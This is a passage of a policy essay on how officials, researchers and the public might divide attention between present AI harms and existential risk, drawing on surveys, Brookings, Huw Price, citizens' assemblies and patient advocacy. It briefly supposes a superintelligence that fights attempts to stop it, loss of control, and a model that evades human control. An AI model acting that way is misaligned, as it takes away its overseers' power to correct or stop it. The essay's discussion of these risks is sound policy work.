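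Polarisation is a more immediate danger. Gold reported that in late 2025 almost the same share of Republicans and Democrats told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI. A year later, Democrats were winning elections by campaigning against technology companies. If Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, it will be very hard to find 60 votes in the Senate. Something like this happened to the nuclear freeze campaign, which lost much of its force after Mondale's defeat. Defeating the ban on state AI laws took populists on the right as well as Democrats, which shows the value of keeping support in both parties.

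Violence is a real danger, but it is hard to say how much campaigning adds to it. The man police arrested for April's attack on Sam Altman's home had written about extinction. Transformer reports that police arrested two other people for shooting at the house within 48 hours. They reportedly had no connection with him, so hostility to AI executives was not confined to one online group. The article also argues that climate activism grew into a mass movement without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives, and that organisations can give angry people something better to do. The analogy is plausible, but it doesn't measure the effect of AI campaigning on violence.

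The effect of leaders' statements is clearer. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words. Leicht cites research on protest suggesting that a radical group can help moderates as long as the public sees the two as clearly separate. In AI safety, radicals and moderates often share donors and friends, and sometimes staff, so keeping them separate would take deliberate effort from both.

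## Why policymakers and researchers also need guidance on priorities

The advice to concentrate on deployed systems is based on what someone with little time and no specialist skills, such as a nurse with one free hour, can't do. That reasoning about skill doesn't apply to legislators or alignment researchers. A legislator doesn't need to know how a model learns, because she can call witnesses, hire advisers and vote money for research, and an alignment researcher already has the rare skills. Both need some other reason to put deployed systems first.

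A member of the public, such as a nurse, can focus on deployed AI systems and leave extinction risk to specialists only if someone trains those specialists, pays them and acts on what they find. If research funders did the same and moved their whole budgets to deployed systems, the nurse would have no specialists to rely on.

Policymakers, researchers and the public read the same articles, and some writers address officials and researchers directly. For example, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that policymakers and AI researchers work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

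### How much effort, and when

The most explicit advice of this kind comes from Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), which says that policymakers and researchers should give "the bulk of their time and energy" to more urgent risks. It accepts that nobody has solved alignment, and that a superintelligence with a badly specified goal might fight anyone who tried to stop it. But it argues that work on existential risk can wait, because general intelligence seems remote enough to leave researchers plenty of time, and because their resources are shrinking.

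The claim about time has aged badly. In July 2025 Brookings argued that larger training runs were bringing smaller improvements, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do research as well as an ordinary human technician. Thirteen months later, Chen and colleagues' agents outdid experienced researchers at repairing faults in small models, though in a comparison that favoured the agents. That is a long way from superintelligence, but an official who followed the advice because the danger was remote should now look at it again. (Meta, which builds frontier models, is an unrestricted donor to Brookings, which says that donations do not influence its findings.)

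In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments already follow this principle when they examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending home one person with a heart attack would be much worse. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough comparison. He estimates that it has one serious accident per ten million flights, and treats that rate as the most risk anyone should accept from a technology that might threaten humanity. Anyone who wants to dismiss the danger therefore has to show that it is extremely unlikely.

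Price's example of getting this wrong is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its boosters fail. NASA officials objected, the engineers' own managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated it at about 1 in 100. NASA had a procedure for hearing such warnings, but Price thought that AI had no equivalent yet, so scientific journals and academies had to take on part of the job.

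A low bar for taking a risk seriously gives an official reason not to ignore it, but doesn't settle how much she should spend on it. An emergency department can examine every patient with chest pain and still keep most of its staff for infections and broken bones. Price wants people to work on both kinds of risk, and Brookings wants alignment research to continue, so both could accept a budget that spent four-fifths on present harms. They disagree mainly about the burden of proof. Brookings would wait for signs that general intelligence is close, while Price would prepare unless someone showed that the danger was tiny.

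*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) gives another reason not to wait, which is that decisions made now can constrain later ones. Research programmes, laws and partnerships set up for today's problems may still be in place when more powerful systems arrive. This can help, as Britain's Online Safety Act did when ministers turned to chatbots. It can also do harm, because a legislature that regulates only products on sale may not return to the subject for years, and in the meantime companies can use more dangerous models internally. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh add that people who work on present harms could learn from the forecasting done by people who work on long-term risks. Their article is a short commentary and doesn't measure how strongly early choices constrain later ones.

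### Lists without a ranking

Officials who want a more authoritative source than an essay can turn to the *International AI Safety Report*, which the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 30 governments support. Its 2026 edition sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as job losses. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. The report summarizes the evidence but deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so legislators have to look elsewhere for guidance on what to do first.

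*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives researchers more detailed guidance. It came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of competing American companies and Chinese universities. It groups technical research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment. The first area covers effects on jobs, misinformation and privacy, as well as loss of control. The paper also identifies research that competitors would benefit from sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information.

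This list is useful, but it doesn't rank the topics. People with very different fears can agree on a list that includes everyone's topic, but a funder who can afford only one of two good projects still has to choose. Song and colleagues also left out policy research, although they say that technical solutions alone won't be enough.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

One way to choose is a three-part test that is popular in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. It asks three questions about a problem:

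- *Importance*: how much good would it do to solve the whole problem?
- *Tractability*: if people put in, say, 10% more work, how much more of the problem would they solve?
- *Neglectedness*: by what percentage would one more researcher increase the work?

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote the test as a product in which the middle terms cancel:

*good per researcher = (good / share solved) × (share solved / % more work) × (% more work / researcher)*

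This restates the earlier calculation about the nurse's hour. Importance corresponds to *L*, the expected loss, and the other two factors together correspond to *q*, the fraction of the loss that one person's effort removes.

One near-term research question is how a hospital can find out whether its software ranks patients unfairly, and there is good evidence that researchers can make progress on it. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, mention an American health system that used past spending to estimate how much care patients needed. The system had spent less on Black patients, so the software underestimated their needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who revealed the fault in *Science* in 2019, calculated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

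A long-range question is how people can supervise an AI system whose work no human can judge. Anthropic's experiment with weak models teaching stronger ones produced mixed evidence on this.

The numbers below are invented to show how the test works.

| | Unfair hospital software | Supervising AI that nobody can check |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: value of a full solution | 1 | 100 |
| Tractability: share solved if the work doubled | 10% | 1% |
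| Researchers now | 1,000 | 200 |
| Neglectedness: increase from one more researcher | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Good that one more researcher does | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

With these numbers, a researcher does 50 times as much good on the long-range question. But if Andrew Ng was right that nobody can work on it productively yet, doubling the work might solve only 0.01% of the problem. The value of one more researcher would then fall to 0.00005, half the value of her working on hospital software. A much lower chance of extinction would also reverse the result, as in the nurse's example.

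Neglectedness is hard to measure, even though it seems to require only counting people and money. Bristow and colleagues report that critics of work on existential risk think it takes too large a share of resources, while some people who do that work dispute that the imbalance exists. The number of alignment researchers depends on who counts as one. A field can also be small because good researchers looked at the problem and gave up.

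A funder placing hundreds of researchers must also consider that each new person adds a smaller percentage to a field as it grows. If the other numbers stayed the same, the long-range question would lose its advantage once about 10,000 people were working on it, since one more would increase the work by only 0.01%. So someone who accepts every number in the table has a strong reason to want more than 200 researchers working on superintelligence, but no reason to want all AI researchers to work on it.

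Someone who thinks the worst-off should come first may reject the test altogether. It adds up benefits without asking who receives them.

### Present harms as a cause of existential risk

The test also treats the two research questions as separate, although some present harms might make an existential catastrophe more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) explore this possibility in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. An *existential risk factor* may not destroy humanity's future by itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

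Some researchers describe several ways AI could contribute to existential risk without superintelligence. Rivalry over AI between the United States and China could discourage cooperation and push both to skip safety precautions. Technology companies may become too powerful to regulate. When Australia planned to make them pay for news in 2021, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. AI surveillance gives governments more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them. At the extreme, it might help a dictatorship last forever, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if it didn't kill everyone.

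An invented example shows how much such a route might matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a great-power war this century, and the chance of an existential catastrophe is 3% with a war and 1% without one. The total risk is then 1.2%:

*(0.10 × 0.03) + (0.90 × 0.01) = 0.012*

If AI-generated false reports raised the chance of war from 10% to 11%, the total would rise to 1.22%. That increase of 1 in 5,000 is 2,000 times the limit that Price borrows from aviation.

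Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present all this as a hypothesis. They also leave out most of the ways AI could help people deal with existential dangers, so their paper can't show whether present AI raises or lowers the total risk.

Their argument gives an official who fears extinction a reason to work on some near-term issues, such as arms races, mass surveillance and false information. It gives much less reason to work on others. Unfair hospital software, for example, could contribute to extinction only through a longer chain of events, such as the one Loi and colleagues describe, in which violations of rights weaken democracy. The harm to patients is still a good reason for the official to fix the software.

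### What experts and the public put first

If neither a list nor a formula settles the order of priorities, someone has to use judgement, and experts and the public don't always agree. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and, separately, about 1,000 AI experts. The table shows the share of each group who were extremely or very concerned about four issues (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*).

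| Issue | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Bias | 55% | 55% |
| Loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Loss of jobs | 25% | 56% |

The difference over jobs doesn't necessarily mean the public is wrong. Experts know more about the technology, but few of them study labour markets, and 76% thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Experts also doubted that their own field listens to everyone. While 73% said that people who design AI take the views of White adults into account at least somewhat well, only 27% said so about Black adults.

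The comparison gives no figures for extinction, but a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) measured concern about existential risk. In the summer of 2024, they asked AI researchers around the world, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3.4% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues present this result as a corrective to the attention existential risk gets in the media and policy.

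The 3.4% figure for existential risk is weaker evidence about researchers' priorities than it looks, because no worry was very common. The largest category, malicious use, had 10.6%, and bias had only 4.5%, so anyone who concludes from the 3.4% that researchers don't consider extinction a priority would have to conclude nearly the same about bias. The figure also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues categorized the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together the five categories come to at most 12%, though some answers had more than one label, and not everyone who mentioned alignment was thinking of extinction.

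Fewer than one in ten of the invited researchers finished the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the social effects of AI. Even so, their answers don't fit well with the idea that AI researchers in general are preoccupied with extinction. When they chose from a list of possible harms, they picked the same top three as the British public: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

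A majority also thought that the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities. A minister who leaves those priorities to experts therefore leaves them partly to the companies that employ or fund those experts.

### What a citizens' assembly could decide

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, found that many researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning more in how people use AI than in what researchers develop. They also tend to assume that people worry because they don't understand the technology.

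Some of the public want an earlier say. CaSE's *Public Attitudes to R&D* (2026), based on a survey of 8,000 British adults, found that 41% were interested in helping researchers choose topics and design studies, and 26% in contributing to decisions about funding or policy. The questions were about research in general, and expressing interest takes much less effort than spending a weekend taking part.

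Organisers of a *citizens' assembly* select members by lot so that they roughly match the population. The members hear evidence, discuss it and vote on recommendations, but the government decides how much power the assembly has. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended legalising it. The government then held a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. France's climate convention had less influence. President Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but he rejected some, and parliament weakened others. Belgium brought together 60 citizens to discuss AI in 2024.

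Assemblies are best suited to questions about values. Members could decide how long they would wait for a useful medical AI system so that testers could look for rare dangers, much as members of the public have helped choose rules for chatbots. Assembly members can't work out whether a method of supervising AI is reliable.

How to split a budget between present harms and existential risk depends partly on what people value and partly on the chance of a catastrophe, which experts dispute. An assembly that heard only from Price would probably choose a different budget from one that heard only from Brookings, so whoever picked the witnesses could decide the result. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking for three budgets, assuming the chance of extinction this century is 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Experts would still argue about which number is right, but ministers would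 know what the public wanted in each case.

Less formal research can also reveal concerns missing from official lists, although it doesn't show how to divide a budget. For example, *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, examined what people in different British communities expect of AI.

### What patients changed in medical research

Medicine has decades of experience with public pressure on research. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS and their supporters taught themselves virology and clinical trial design. The sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* how these activists first protested against American health agencies and then won seats on the committees that planned trials. They pushed for faster access to experimental drugs and for trials that patients would be willing to join. Scientists still developed the drugs, but they lacked the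 activists' knowledge of living with the disease.

Breast cancer campaigners persuaded Congress to include $210 million for breast cancer research in the 1993 defence budget, and patients still help to judge applications to the research programme.

Research funding doesn't always match need. Cary Gross and colleagues compared what the US National Institutes of Health spent on 29 conditions in 1996 with the harm each condition caused. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received more than expected for the harm they caused, while chronic lung disease, peptic ulcers and conditions around birth received less. Advocacy may be one reason, but scientists may also have had better ideas about some diseases than others.

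Rachel Kahn Best followed 53 diseases over 19 years and found stronger evidence that advocacy mattered. Diseases with active organisations gained funding. The campaigns also led politicians to see research money as a benefit to patients, so their views about which patients deserved help mattered more when they compared diseases. This put people at a disadvantage if others blamed their disease on their behaviour.

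Pressure can also lead to action before the evidence supports it. In the 1990s, patients and their lawyers pushed American insurers to pay for very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by bone marrow transplants, as a treatment for breast cancer. Tens of thousands of women had this gruelling treatment outside trials, which made it harder to find volunteers for the trials testing whether it worked. Those trials mostly found that patients lived no longer than with standard treatment.

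The families who sued Character.AI and OpenAI resemble these patient groups. They know what happened to their children and can tell officials which failures a company's tests missed. Extinction would leave no survivors or bereaved parents to lobby for research, so research on preventing it would probably lose funding if organised victims set the priorities. Wealthy donors partly make up for this, but they distort priorities in other ways. One option is to give affected people seats on the panels that judge individual projects, as the breast cancer programme does, and to decide separately how to divide the total budget.

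### Policies that serve both, and policies that don't

Officials can act before they settle every priority. *Bridging the gap* proposes that the two camps use what lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Brauner and Chan, who helped write the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and collect signatures for it, think there is plenty of room for this because present and future harms share causes. Developers can't make AI systems reliably do what they intend, and competition rewards companies that release systems without enough testing.

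They propose independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, government monitoring of large-scale computing, and more public money for research on safety and social effects. The table compares two of these with two other common proposals.

| Policy | Against present harms | Against existential risk | Where the two concerns diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Have found bias in facial recognition | Could find a model that evades human control | Which tests auditors run first |
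| Liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Discourages smaller disasters | Nobody can sue after extinction |
| Incident reporting | Shows which products hurt people | Reveals near misses | Whether companies must report failures that hurt nobody |
| Monitoring of computing power | Does little about simple software | Shows who is training the most powerful models | Whether it is worth the cost |

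Audits and incident reporting are the best candidates for a policy that addresses both near-term harms and existential risk, but the two concerns can require different reporting rules. SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable loss of control may be enough for a legislator who cares about present victims, but one who fears an AI takeover wants reports of failures that precede any injury. A broader definition would serve both, but it would mean more paperwork for companies and more reports for officials to read.

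Liability deters smaller harms better than catastrophes. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the possible damage exceeds that amount. Liability gives a chatbot company a good reason to protect children, but not nearly enough reason to avoid a catastrophe that would do many times more damage than the company could pay for.

Limits on training cause a real conflict. A halt to more powerful models would not affect the software that already ranks patients in the nurse's hospital, and it might delay better diagnostic tools. Someone who thinks loss of control is practically impossible will see a drawback and almost no benefit in a halt, while someone who puts the risk at 10% will consider the delay a small sacrifice. Bristow and colleagues trace many of the disputes about proportionate regulation to this difference in probability, which no wording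 of the law will remove.

Open models divide people in a similar way. Most researchers in the UCL survey wanted developers to make advanced models open source, although the survey didn't define the term. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, outsiders can examine it for bias and adapt it without depending on a large company. But the developer can't take it back if it turns out to be dangerous.

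A legislator could start with audits and incident reports, which don't require agreement about the odds of extinction, and use the findings to decide whether to limit AI training. This order makes sense if there is time. But if superintelligence is only three years away, it may arrive before the audits have found much, so a legislator who takes that possibility seriously has to vote on training limits with the evidence she has now.
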